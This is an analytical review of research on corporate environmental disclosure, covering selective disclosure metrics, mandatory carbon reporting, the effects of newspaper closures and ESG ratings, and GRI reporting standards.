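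According to SMU Cox, Tomar's business school, his evidence pointed to benchmarking, in which a facility compares its figures with its competitors' and tries to catch up with the better ones. He had expected investors, environmental groups and regulators to put direct pressure on the facilities. Worries about future legislation seem to have motivated the facilities, presumably because one that emits more than its competitors has more to fear from a limit on emissions. Outside scrutiny may therefore have mattered even though nobody was confronting each facility about its figures.

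Tomar also tried to separate the effect of publishing emissions from the effect of measuring them. A company that has to measure its emissions may find waste it can cheaply eliminate, even if no one else sees the figures. He found that measurement alone did not seem to reduce emissions. The effect of benchmarking is harder to separate from the fear of legislation because, in his account, that fear makes companies care about the comparison. Emissions could also have fallen after publication because of other changes in those years, such as cheaper natural gas, unless those changes affected the comparison facilities equally.

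The United Kingdom provides a useful check because its disclosure law applied to only some European companies. Since 2013, listed companies incorporated there have had to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared the change in these companies' emissions with the change at other European companies. The British companies reduced their emissions by about 8% more, with no significant change in their gross margins.

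This method removes the effect of events that hit all of Europe equally, such as a recession, but not the effect of other British policies that began at about the same time. A minimum carbon price for British power stations also started in 2013, so cuts at those plants are weak evidence for the effect of disclosure. The comparison can't show whether companies were responding to investors, customers or each other.

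The estimated reductions of 7.9% in America and 8% in Britain match closely, but other estimates for Britain are about twice as large. Downar and colleagues had estimated a reduction of 14–18% in a 2020 draft, depending on the specification, and Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the effect of the same British law at about 16%. The estimates all show that emissions fell, but the size of the estimated reduction depends a good deal on the choices researchers make.

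None of these studies measured selective disclosure. The mandatory programmes also came later, when companies faced different fuel prices and a different political climate, so compulsion may not explain why they had an effect and the voluntary registry did not.

### Proposals to end most American reporting

In September 2025, EPA proposed to end reporting for most of the industries in its programme. The National Association of Manufacturers puts the number at 46 of 47 categories of emitter, with the petroleum industry treated separately (*EPA Pushes Back GHG Reporting Deadline as It Contemplates the Program's Future*). The attorneys general of 23 states supported the cutback in *Comments of the Attorneys General* (2025).

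In February 2026, the EPA issued a final rule, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026), that moved the deadline for reports on 2025 emissions from March 31 to October 30, 2026, and left the other requirements in force. According to Chemnick (2026), in *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*, the requirements applied to about 8,200 large emitters, and the agency expected to complete the repeal by October.

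In mid-2026 the repeal was still a proposal. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond, in *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting*, advised companies to stay ready to report to EPA and to track state programmes, which might continue or grow even if the federal one ended. It also noted that many industry comments had asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme. That August, Otchere (2026), in *Inside the struggle to dismantle America’s greenhouse gas data*, wrote that the oil and gas industry wanted weaker methane reporting rules but was trying to save the federal system because it relied on the data.

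## A study of 4,750 companies in 45 countries

Kim and Lyon could check American utilities' reports against fuel records. Most companies have no comparable records, and many cause dozens of kinds of pollution, so comparing them across industries and countries requires a different measure. In *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis, Toffel and Zhou (2016) built one and used it to test whether companies disclose less selectively when they have more reason to expect outside scrutiny.

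The study covers 4,750 listed companies between 2004 and 2007, when environmental reporting was spreading among large companies. The companies came from 45 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China, but more than half had their headquarters in the United States, the United Kingdom or Japan. The sample included four companies from Hungary and two from Peru.

### Two disclosure ratios

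The data came from Trucost, a company that estimates the environmental damage businesses cause and sells the estimates to investors, governments and researchers. Trucost divides a company's revenue among 464 industries and uses national pollution registries to decide which environmental indicators are relevant to each industry. It tracks more than 700 indicators, including emissions to air, land and water and the use of resources such as oil and metals. Its researchers then search the company's reports and website and count how many of the relevant indicators the company discloses. They accept only figures for worldwide operations, so a company that reports releasing arsenic without giving the amount gets no credit for disclosing it.

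The absolute disclosure ratio is

indicators disclosed / relevant indicators

This ratio treats a trivial pollutant and a deadly one alike. To allow for the difference, Trucost estimates how much of each pollutant the company releases and multiplies the amount by its cost to society, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. The weighted disclosure ratio is

damage from the disclosed indicators / damage from all relevant indicators

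The selective disclosure magnitude is the absolute ratio minus the weighted one. It is high when a company discloses many indicators that account for little of its environmental damage.

In an early 2014 draft of *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure*, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railroad with 27 relevant indicators. It looks very open because it discloses 22 of them, an absolute ratio of 22/27, or 0.81. But those 22 account for only 51% of its environmental damage. The five it leaves out, which might include ammonia and methane, account for the rest. The railroad's selective disclosure magnitude is the difference, 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

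In the appendix to the published article, Marquis and colleagues use a simpler example of a company with only two relevant indicators. Its greenhouse gases do $300,000 of damage a year, and the arsenic it releases into rivers does $700,000.

| What the company discloses | Absolute ratio | Weighted ratio | Selective disclosure magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases only | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
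| Arsenic only | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full disclosure and complete silence both score 0 on the selective disclosure magnitude. The measure can therefore show that companies under pressure have stopped disclosing selectively to flatter themselves, but not whether they now disclose everything or nothing.

Scores below zero are also hard to interpret. The company that discloses only its arsenic gets a lower score than the one that discloses both pollutants, although it tells the public less. A fall from 0.3 to 0 means that a company's disclosures no longer give a misleading impression, but a further fall to −0.3 may only mean that it has stopped reporting its minor pollutants.

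### Which companies were less selective

Heavy polluters have more reason to disclose selectively because they have more to hide, but omissions are also riskier for them because activists and regulators watch them more closely. Marquis and colleagues predicted that the scrutiny would matter more, making heavy polluters less selective. They also expected less selectivity in countries with many environmental groups, strong civil liberties or close ties to the rest of the world, and thought these conditions would affect heavy polluters most. Finally, they expected companies that listed their shares or sold their products abroad to pick up stricter norms of openness.

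The published article and the draft describe the same sample and main result, that more damaging companies were less selective. The table gives the draft's estimates, which adjust for differences in industry, size, profits and national wealth, among other things. A "step" is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely companies or countries differ.

| Characteristic | Estimated change in selective disclosure magnitude | Statistically significant? |
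|---|---|---|
| One step more environmental damage | −0.101 | Yes |
| One step more environmental groups per person | +0.003 | No |
| One step stronger civil liberties and political rights | +0.001 | No |
| One step more globalised home country | −0.105 | Yes |
| Shares listed on a foreign exchange | −0.027 | Yes |
| All sales abroad, compared with none | −0.019 | Borderline |

The magnitude has a standard deviation of 0.23, so a one-step increase in damage is associated with a fall of 0.44 standard deviations, which is substantial for a study of this kind. The estimate for globalisation is about as large.

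Environmental groups and civil liberties made no difference to the score on average, but the effect of damage was slightly stronger where they were stronger. One step more damage goes with a score 0.103 lower in a country with an average number of groups, and 0.119 lower in a country one step above that average. For civil liberties the range is narrower still, because most of the sample comes from free countries. The score is about 0.108 lower in the freest countries and 0.091 lower in a country one step below the average.

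The same estimates imply that cleaner companies were slightly *more* selective where there were more environmental groups. One step more groups goes with a score 0.018 higher for a company one step cleaner than average, and 0.014 lower for a company one step dirtier. The average effect is close to zero because these two nearly cancel out. The figures give no support for the idea that a new environmental group makes all local companies more candid.

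The count of groups is crude, though. Marquis and Toffel used the number of organisations in each country that belonged to the International Union for Conservation of Nature in 2003, divided by population. A large campaigning group counts the same as a small wildlife society, and the count doesn't measure whether any of these groups looked at a company's report.

Some of the smaller results need care as well. The draft describes companies without a foreign listing as nearly twice as selective as those with one, but this compares two negative scores, −0.051 and −0.106. The gap between them is also about double the 0.027 in the main results. For sales abroad, the researchers had no data for 9,608 of their 15,037 yearly observations. Marquis, Toffel and Zhou later added a finding on listings in *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a summary of the article: heavy polluters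 with shares on a foreign exchange were especially unselective. (The summary gives 46 countries and the years 2005 to 2008, where the article has 45 and 2004 to 2007.)

The study is weak evidence about the effect of journalists. Marquis and Toffel included each country's press freedom only as a control variable, using an index of censorship and threats to reporters. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale is associated with a score 0.069 lower, but the margin of error runs from about −0.17 to +0.04, which is consistent with a large effect or none. Press freedom is also a poor measure of coverage, because reporters who are free to investigate a cement company may never do so.

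### Other explanations for the pattern

Marquis and colleagues inferred scrutiny from the environmental damage a company did and from its home country rather than observing it directly, so some other difference between heavy polluters and other companies could explain the results. For example, heavy polluters may more often be legally required to measure their emissions, and a company that already has the figures can publish them with little extra effort.

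The study also compares different companies rather than following each one as the pressure on it changes. Civil liberties and globalisation change little in four years, so the evidence about these national characteristics amounts to 45 cases, despite the thousands of companies.

Another problem with the globalisation finding is that it was no longer statistically significant when Marquis and Toffel used a different statistical method to deal with missing data. They point out that this method, unlike their main one, ignores the grouping of companies within countries, but they accept that the result casts some doubt on the finding.

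The average score in the sample was −0.10, which means the indicators a typical company disclosed covered a disproportionately large share of its damage. By this measure, the study mostly compares companies that were not greenwashing. A company one step more damaging than average would score about −0.20, which is further than the average from the score for full disclosure.

A company can easily get such a low score by publishing a single number. Suppose a cement maker and a food company each have 20 relevant indicators and disclose only their greenhouse gas emissions. These emissions cause 80% of the cement maker's damage and 20% of the food company's.

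| Company | Total damage | Absolute ratio | Weighted ratio | Selective disclosure magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cement maker | $100 million | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.75 |
| Food company | $10 million | 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

Both companies have published one figure and withheld 19, yet the heavier polluter appears far less selective. Marquis and Toffel note that a steel or cement company that reports only greenhouse gases will get a low selectivity score while "keeping a lot undisclosed", but they don't discuss how this could affect their main result. If many companies in those years reported carbon emissions first, the worst carbon emitters would have scored as the least selective even if scrutiny had changed nobody's behaviour.

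Marquis and Toffel compared companies within broad industries, which removes much of the difference between cement and food companies. But one of their categories combines electricity generators with gas suppliers and waste companies, whose damage takes very different forms. Trucost's method makes this problem harder to rule out. As the draft describes it, Trucost estimates damage by multiplying a company's revenue in each industry by a standard amount of pollution per dollar, so two companies with the same revenue from the same industries get the same estimate, even if one runs much cleaner plants. The study's measure of poor environmental performance therefore largely reflects a company's size and how polluting its industry is. The industry also determines how much of the damage a carbon figure covers.

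The same arithmetic might explain why damage mattered more in countries with many environmental groups. If more companies there published a carbon figure, the gap between heavy and light emitters would widen. But when Marquis and Toffel dropped every observation in which a company disclosed nothing, the results in the draft barely changed, which counts against this explanation. They could have tested the main result similarly, by removing greenhouse gases from both ratios.

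The interactions also depend on how the researchers framed their questions. *When Do Firms Greenwash* (Marquis and Toffel, 2012), an earlier version of the study with 4,484 companies in 38 countries, distinguished companies open to criticism on a particular subject from companies that were simply well known. Companies open to criticism were less selective, while well-known companies were less selective only where civil society scrutinised them. By 2014 the hypotheses were about countries' characteristics, and size and reputation had become control variables. The main result held after this change, which makes it more credible. The small interactions are less reliable, because researchers who revise their hypotheses on much the same data have more chances to find one that fits.

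Other researchers have since used the measure. In *Quantifying firm-level greenwashing*, Lublóy, Keresztúri and Berlinger reviewed 111 studies that quantify greenwashing and found 11 that used it. Their most serious criticism is that a company's score would stay the same if it halved all its pollution but reported the same indicators. This is a real defect in a measure of greenwashing in the broad sense, meaning a mismatch between words and deeds. It matters less for selective disclosure, because a company that pollutes less but hides the same share of its damage is still disclosing selectively.

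Two of their other objections matter more here. Trucost checks whether a company gives a figure but not whether the figure is right, so a company that understates its emissions gets full credit. A company may also omit a figure by oversight or because it never measured the pollutant.

Lublóy and colleagues describe a method that avoids this second problem. In a 2023 study, Xia and co-authors compared companies' reports with official records of environmental penalties and counted a company as greenwashing if it had received a penalty and left it out. A company knows when a regulator has fined it, so the omission is probably deliberate. The method covers only offences that a regulator has caught, and it reveals little in countries where companies usually have to disclose their fines.

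### When scrutiny disappears

A better test of scrutiny would look at companies that suddenly gain or lose it for reasons unrelated to their own behaviour. No such test seems to exist for scrutiny by environmental groups. These groups choose their targets, and if they choose the worst polluters, a simple comparison will make activism look as if it causes pollution.

*Does information disclosure mitigate air pollution* used differences in when and where China enforced a new regulation on publishing air pollution data to estimate its effect. Satellite measurements from 2005 to 2019 indicate that the regulation reduced fine particles in the air by 2.7%. Local governments seem to have paid more attention to pollution once the data were public, and some heavily polluting businesses shut down. Cleaner air matters more than fuller company reports, but this result doesn't show whether the reports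 became fuller.

The best evidence comes from American local newspapers, many of which have closed or shrunk because their own business was failing. *Green dies in darkness* (Jiang and Kong, 2024) compared industrial plants in counties that lost a newspaper with plants that the same companies owned elsewhere. Toxic emissions rose by 10% at the plants in counties that lost a newspaper, because those plants released more toxic chemicals per unit of output, not because they produced more. The effect was larger where there had been few newspapers to begin with, and the spread of online media did not make up for the loss.

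Comparing plants with the same owner rules out explanations that apply to the whole company, such as a new chief executive who cares less about the environment. But as with the studies of mandatory reporting, the estimate would be too high if companies moved their dirtiest processes to the plants under less scrutiny.

Companies also seem to break more rules when local newspapers close. Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022), in *When the local newspaper leaves town*, found that violations at local facilities rose by 1.1% after a closure and penalties by 15.2%. These figures cover breaches of securities and consumer protection law as well as pollution, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* (2021). They could be too low, since regulators may catch fewer offences without newspaper stories to alert them.

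These studies show that journalists restrain what companies do, which is different from what companies disclose. Xu, Yu and colleagues come closest to the question of selective disclosure in *When the Press Falls Silent* (2025). They found that American companies were more likely to exaggerate their environmental performance after a local newspaper closed, with the strongest effect among large companies and those with a good reputation.

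This contrasts with Marquis and colleagues, who found the clearest signs of restraint among heavy polluters. Lyon and Maxwell's model could fit both results, because the companies that stop boasting under pressure are those with good reputations, and they should boast more once the pressure is gone.

Research on financial reporting is divided. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Firm Behavior* found that companies near Boston became more likely to misstate their accounts after the *Wall Street Journal* closed its bureau there in 2009. But W. P. Carey magazine's *Extra, extra* describes research by Min Kim and Roger White in which companies did not become less transparent when local newspapers closed, and made extra efforts to be transparent. Companies may need investors' attention enough to replace the lost coverage themselves, and a company with nothing to hide would have good reason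 to do so.

Lee, Wu and Bednar (2026), in *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, studied how local newspapers can expose a company but can also print friendly stories about it, such as one about a park it paid for. Their data cover 3,441 American companies from 1996 to 2014, including companies in 76 counties where a newspaper closed, merged or stopped printing daily. They could check how much coverage disappeared for 54 companies, which seven local newspapers had featured in an average of about ten articles before the decline and fewer than one afterwards.

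Companies' social responsibility scores rose by an average of 0.35 after their local newspaper declined. The score counts a company's good practices and subtracts its bad ones, in areas that include the environment. A diagnostic check in the same study produced an overall estimate of 1.47, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Scores rose most for companies that national newspapers covered heavily and fell slightly for those they rarely covered. One executive told the researchers that when local coverage dried up, the company put more into sustainability reports and national initiatives, because otherwise nobody important was paying attention.

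The companies also issued more press releases about their good works. The plants that Jiang and Kong studied released more toxic chemicals in places that had lost their reporters. No study has tracked both emissions and publicity at the same companies, but if both trends occurred together, the public would have heard more good news and less bad news as pollution got worse.

The scores come from MSCI, a company that rates businesses for investors, and may have risen partly because MSCI had less information about misconduct. If it learned about misconduct from local newspapers, it would have recorded fewer bad practices after the newspapers declined, even if companies behaved no better. Lee and colleagues found that the number of good practices rose as well, so this can't be the whole explanation unless MSCI also relied on companies' press releases to count good practices.

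## Environmental ratings and how rated companies respond

MSCI, whose scores Lee and colleagues used, bought one of the oldest rating firms, KLD, in 2010. KLD had begun rating American companies around 1990 for investors who cared about more than profit. Its analysts read regulatory filings, companies' own reports, news stories and the findings of government agencies and campaign groups, and they spoke to managers. They gave each company "strengths" for things such as recycling or clean energy and "concerns" for things such as hazardous waste or trouble with regulators. These short lists let investors compare ten paper companies without reading all those documents, which few would do even for one company.

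A bad rating can shame a company's managers, who may have to explain it to colleagues and the press. It can also cost the company money if investors react. Social Science Space (2012) summarised research by Lyon and Jay Shimshack on *Newsweek*'s 2009 environmental ranking of the 500 largest American companies. After publication, shares in the top 100 outperformed those in the other 400 by 0.6–1.0%, adjusted for market movements.

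Ratings also show managers which competitors are worth copying. Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, collected examples of simple improvements. One electronics company cut its lead emissions by replacing a solder bath every 24 months instead of every 18. A maker of electrical equipment cut its copper emissions by reducing its wire-cutting margin of error from 10% to 7%.

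These effects are hard to tell apart afterwards. A researcher who sees emissions fall doesn't know whether the managers were ashamed, were worried about the share price, or had just learned about solder baths.

### Companies that KLD rated for the first time

Comparing rated companies with unrated ones is misleading if companies ask for ratings, or if raters pick companies with striking records. Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, avoided this problem by studying an expansion of KLD's coverage. In 2001 KLD began rating every company in the Russell 1000, an index of the largest listed American companies, and in 2003 it added the 2,000 smaller ones in the Russell 2000. KLD chose these companies by size, so a company's environmental record didn't affect whether it was rated.

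Chatterji and Toffel measured toxic emissions as the outcome, using companies' reports to the EPA's Toxics Release Inventory. American plants in covered industries must report their releases of some 650 chemicals each year. The researchers counted a company as poorly rated if it had at least one environmental concern and no strengths.

The poorly rated companies cut their emissions more than unrated companies and more than newly rated companies with better marks. The unrated companies show what would probably have happened to emissions without the ratings. The better-rated companies received the same new attention from KLD without the criticism, so their smaller cuts suggest that criticism contributed to the larger cuts at the poorly rated companies.

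Some of the poorly rated companies might have improved even without the ratings. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found in *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* that KLD's concerns summarised past environmental performance fairly well. A company could therefore receive a concern after an unusually bad year, such as one with a large spill, and its performance would probably look better the next year even if the rating had no effect.

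Chatterji and Toffel expected poorly rated companies to respond most where improvement was cheap or brought the greatest benefit. A company that pollutes more per dollar of revenue than others in its industry probably has cheap improvements left to make. A company in a heavily regulated industry has more to gain from a better record.

Sharkey and Bromley repeated the basic comparison with 252 companies between 2000 and 2004, and their results cast doubt on the role of criticism. Relative to unrated companies, poorly rated ones cut their emissions by an estimated 83% and other rated companies by 92%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Most of the other rated companies had neither strengths nor concerns, so they had little to be ashamed of. These figures suggest that being rated led companies to cut emissions, with no clear additional effect from a poor rating.

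Neither percentage describes a typical company. Sharkey and Bromley analysed the logarithm of emissions, adding one pound to each figure so they could include companies that reported zero. On that scale, cutting emissions from 10,000 pounds to zero counts about 13 times as much as halving them. A few companies whose reported emissions fell to zero could therefore account for much of the estimate.

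### Companies whose competitors are rated

Sharkey and Bromley mainly asked whether a company also reacts when KLD rates its competitors. If more competitors are rated, customers and investors can more easily find an alternative to a company with a bad rating, and managers have more good examples to learn from. Even an unrated company may pollute less if it expects to be rated next. Sharkey and Bromley compare this to earlier research on water pollution, which found that fines against a few companies reduced pollution across a whole state.

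Sharkey and Bromley treated companies as competitors if their annual filings described their products in similar words. On average, KLD had rated 26% of a company's competitors. They followed each company as that share changed, allowing for its size, its number of plants (a company can lower its total emissions by selling one) and whether its competitors' emissions were falling.

A company's emissions were 6.6% lower on average for each additional percentage point of its competitors that had a rating. The response came mainly from companies that were rated themselves, and it varied by industry. The table shows the study's estimates as the percentage change in emissions for each additional point.

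| Type of industry | Poorly rated companies | Other rated companies | Unrated companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| More regulated, such as chemicals and utilities | −26% | −11% | −7% |
| Less regulated | No clear change | −9% | No clear change |
| More competitive | −32% | −11% | No clear change |
| Less competitive | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

Poorly rated companies responded only where regulators were already strict or customers could easily go elsewhere. This fits Chatterji and Toffel's expectation about regulation. It also suggests that a rating is a poor substitute for regulation, since it had the least effect on poorly rated companies where regulation was weakest.

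The estimated effects are implausibly large, though. At 32% per point, ten more points would eliminate 98% of a company's emissions. Only about 70 of the 854 yearly observations concern poorly rated companies, so each estimate for them comes from a few dozen observations. In competitive industries, poorly rated companies with an average share of rated competitors even seemed to emit *more* than unrated companies did. Sharkey and Bromley suggest that these companies may have decided to concentrate on sales at the expense of the environment.

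The timing of KLD's expansion is another difficulty, because it raised the share of rated competitors for many companies at once, in 2001 and 2003. Sharkey and Bromley could account for a steady downward trend in emissions but not for events in particular years, such as the recession of 2001. The recession is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since it should have reduced emissions at unrated companies too. But rated and unrated companies differ in size, so the recession may not have affected them equally.

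Companies also report their own toxic emissions, so some of the reported reductions could be false. Sharkey and Bromley reasoned that false reports would be rarer where inspections are common. They found that the reductions were no smaller among companies headquartered in states with frequent inspections. This is only mildly reassuring, because inspectors visit plants, which may be in a different state from the headquarters.

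### Raters who disagree

KLD was one of few raters in its early years. Investors can now choose between many, and a company that wants a better rating has to decide which rater's score to improve. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' ESG ratings, which combine environmental, social and governance performance, for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two raters' scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. The average was 0.53 for the environmental part alone. The correlation between credit ratings is about 0.99.

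A company that one rater, Sustainalytics, placed in the top tenth could be below average according to another. To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water or lobbying, and averaged each rater's indicators within each category. They then estimated how much each category counted towards each rater's overall score, which let them divide the disagreement into three parts.

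| Source of disagreement | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: raters cover different subjects | One considers lobbying and another ignores it | 38% |
| Measurement: raters use different indicators for the same subject | One judges labour practices by staff turnover and another by court cases | 56% |
| Weight: raters differ on how much a subject matters | Labour practices count for more than lobbying in one rating but not in another | 6% |

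Differences in how raters weight each subject explain very little of their disagreement, so an investor can't resolve most of it by choosing the rater with the right priorities or recalculating the scores with different weights. Raters often reach different conclusions about the same company on the same subject. Even simple facts on public record, such as whether a company belongs to the UN Global Compact, do not always produce close agreement.

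Some of the differences come from raters' general opinions of a company. A rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in the others too. This effect explains 15% of the variation in category scores, after allowing for the company and the category. A manager who improves a company's water use might therefore see little change in its water score if the rater has a low opinion of the company overall.

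Berg and colleagues argue that these mixed signals give companies less reason to improve. That is plausible, but they studied the ratings, not how companies responded to them. Investors pay for ESG ratings, unlike bond ratings, so a company can't shop around for an agency that will give it a better score. But it can still pick the most flattering of six ratings and quote only that one in its annual report.

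### Working on the score

A rating also has little effect on pollution if a company can raise its score by writing more. Some of the raters' eleven indicators for water cover how much water a company uses, but others cover its programmes for managing water, which it can adopt without using any less.

*Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance*, a case study of 15 chemical companies, examines toxic releases, legal compliance and disclosure separately to illustrate the trade-offs in rating. For example, if a rater averages a company's scores of 2 out of 10 for releases and 8 for disclosure, the company gets 5, the same as a company that scores 5 on both. If the first company then improves its reporting enough to score 10 for disclosure, its average rises to 6 and it overtakes the cleaner company without having cut its pollution.

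KLD's strength ratings seem to have had a similar weakness. One was for environmental communications, and Chatterji and colleagues found that strengths did not accurately predict a company's later pollution or legal violations. Concerns were slightly better predictors, since companies with more of them later polluted slightly more. Raters who work mainly from companies' own documents, including those who grade AI developers, are especially vulnerable to this problem.

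The most detailed evidence that organisations learn to target a score comes from American law schools, which the magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks every year. Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because someone is measuring it. *Rating the Rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) describes reactions inside universities ranging from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. Most educators criticise the methods behind the rankings but can't ignore the effect on applications and employers' interest.

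Some law schools improved their graduate employment figures by counting almost any job. *U.S. News* and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules, so that a job in a beauty salon no longer counted the same as one in a law firm. GSRA's *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), an article about Espeland and Sauder's book on the rankings, quotes Sauder describing "a continual game" in which schools find a way around each improvement to the measure.

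A law school has an unusually strong reason to manipulate its ranking because one ranking dominates its field. A company with six raters that disagree gains less by manipulating any one of them, but it also gains less by improving. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings partly because they think it would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

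Companies can also make real reductions that improve the measured total more than they reduce harm. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel studied how thousands of plants responded when the EPA added more chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory. Large companies reduced their total emissions but did not significantly reduce emissions of the most harmful chemicals. Privately owned companies and plants near their company's headquarters made larger cuts in those chemicals. Sharkey and Bromley also measured total pounds, so their results count a pound of mercury the same as a pound of a mild irritant. Harm may therefore have fallen less than total weight did.

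### When a rating changes conduct

Ratings seem to reduce pollution when someone with power over the company cares about the result. Research on activist investors supports this. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2019) found that companies targeted by environmental activist investors reduced their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions by spending more on equipment and other measures to control pollution. The air within a mile of their plants also improved, which would be hard to achieve through false reporting. These investors made specific demands, whereas a rating leaves managers to work out what to change.

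The people a company answers to may also disapprove of what the rater praises. BYU Marriott (2022) describes research on 379 companies in the 1990s, when corporate philanthropy was more controversial than it is now. Companies reduced their charitable giving by about 25% immediately after KLD gave them high marks for it. The researchers write in *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) that they did not expect this. Their result resembles Kim and Lyon's finding that some utilities understated their emission cuts.

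The evidence that ratings sometimes change only disclosure is less direct. The law schools that recounted their graduates' jobs changed only what they disclosed, but the evidence on environmental ratings is mostly about what raters reward. To show that companies take advantage of this, a study would have to follow both their reports and their emissions after a new rating.

Ratings had no detectable effect on most unrated companies outside the heavily regulated industries. Poorly rated companies with little regulation or competition didn't respond to their competitors' ratings either, and campaigners have few other ways to influence an unregulated polluter with captive customers.

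## Sustainability reporting standards and who chooses the metrics

Raters and investors rely heavily on figures that companies publish about themselves, and a company that is free to choose can publish the ones that suit it. Reporting standards limit this choice by specifying in advance what a company must report and how. A standard can set the topics, the definition of each metric, which parts of the company the figures cover, the baseline year and whether an outsider must check the figures.

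A hypothetical paper company with three mills could exploit each of these choices while telling the truth.

| What a standard can fix | What the company could do without it | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | Report its energy savings and ignore the chemicals it discharges into a river | Report the discharges too |
| Definition of the metric | Report that it cut water use from 20 to 18 cubic metres per ton of paper | Add that total water use rose from 10 million to 11.7 million cubic metres, because it made more paper |
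| Part of the company | Give discharges for its two modern mills | Include the old mill, which discharges more than the other two together |
| Comparison year | Compare this year's discharges of 100 tons with 140 tons in a year when its filters failed, a cut of 29% | Compare them with last year's 80 tons, a rise of 25% |
| Outside assurance | Give an average for the months with complete meter readings, which omits the month of a spill | Show its records to a checker, who asks about the missing month |

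The American voluntary registry left several of these choices to companies, and large British companies have used similar freedom in their sustainability reports. *Narrow sustainability reporting boundaries 'can amount to greenwashing'* (Hinks, 2020) described research on the FTSE 100, the largest companies on the London stock exchange, which found that in 72% of their reports the company limited the activities it covered or used illustrative examples to suggest wider compliance.

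### The Global Reporting Initiative

The Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) publishes voluntary standards for reporting an organisation's effects on the economy, the environment and people. The current version, GRI (2021), sets nine requirements for a company that claims to report "in accordance with" the standards. One is to give a fair picture of negative as well as positive impacts. The standards only recommend specific ways to do this, such as not omitting relevant information about negative impacts. They also recommend, but do not require, publishing totals alongside ratios and giving figures for at least two earlier years, which would expose the paper company's claims about its water use and discharges.

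The company also chooses its topics. It has to report on those that reflect its most significant impacts, which GRI calls material topics. More generally, a fact is material if it matters enough that a company must report it. For some industries, GRI lists the topics that are likely to be material, and a company must name any it judges not material and explain why. But GRI sets no minimum number of disclosures for each topic.

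A company that omits a required figure must give one of four reasons: the requirement doesn't apply, the law forbids disclosure, the information is confidential, or the information is unavailable or incomplete. If it gives the last reason, it must also describe what it is doing to get the information. Giving a reason reduces the uncertainty that protects silent managers in Dye's model, because a reader who sees "confidential" next to a missing figure knows that the company is withholding it. The reader learns much less if the company decided that the whole topic was immaterial and GRI has no list for its industry.

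### What highly graded reports left out

An earlier version of the standards graded reports by how fully they covered GRI's indicators. The top grade was A, with a plus for outside assurance. In *Sustainability reports as simulacra*, Boiral (2013) checked 23 reports, 19 graded A+ and four graded A, against outside accounts of what the companies had done in 2007. Eleven of the reports came from energy companies and 12 from mining companies.

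Five researchers searched newspapers, government documents and campaigners' websites for damaging events, such as spills and conflicts with local people. They kept only the 116 events that at least two independent sources described and that fell under a GRI indicator. The companies reported 10% of these events clearly and did not mention 54%. Their accounts of the other 36% were so partial or distorted that a reader would struggle to recognise the problem. The paper's abstract describes 90% of the events as "not reported", but that figure includes the 36%.

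BP was among the companies that reported an event clearly, giving the size of the fine it had paid in Alaska. The energy company RWE mentioned a demand from the European Commission about its distribution networks but left out that the Commission was investigating it for abusing its market position. The mining company Newmont presented its Yanacocha gold mine in Peru as a leader in human rights but omitted complaints about contaminated drinking water and threats to campaigners.

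Teck Cominco's Red Dog Mine in Alaska had the largest toxic releases in the United States, according to the federal inventory. The company acknowledged this but said that 99.9% of the releases were piles of rock that it managed safely on site. This is a reasonable point about the metric, since the inventory counts waste rock as a release even if it never leaves the mine. But the company's report did not mention the more than 770 violations of environmental regulations that people living nearby had announced they would sue over.

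Some omissions are easier to defend than others. Shell, which had the most, left out a lawsuit by employees who accused it of discriminatory hiring. Boiral counted such events whether or not the accusations were justified, but a company might reasonably wait for a court to decide. Mining and energy companies also have more damaging events to report than most companies, so the 54% can't be applied to companies in general.

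Boiral did not compare these reports with reports by companies that did not use GRI, or with the same companies' reports from before they adopted it, so the study can't show whether the standard made disclosure more complete. The research on mandatory carbon reporting doesn't settle this either, because it measured emissions rather than how much companies left out of their reports. Boiral's results do show that a company could earn the highest grade for completeness, and usually pass an outside check, while omitting most of its bad news.

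An outside check can miss such omissions if the checker only compares the figures in a report with the company's records. GRI says that checkers should also be able to consider which information the company selected, but it encourages outside checks, known as assurance, without requiring them. Even figures that have been checked may be hard to use. ESCP's *Corporate sustainability reporting deserves better* describes a company that had limited assurance, in which the checker does less work than in a full audit and concludes only that nothing suggested a serious error. A financial database listed the emissions that nuclear power had avoided as the company's actual emissions of nitrogen and sulphur oxides. The database provider may have made the mistake, though a clearer report would have made it less likely.

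### The European standards and the materiality assessment

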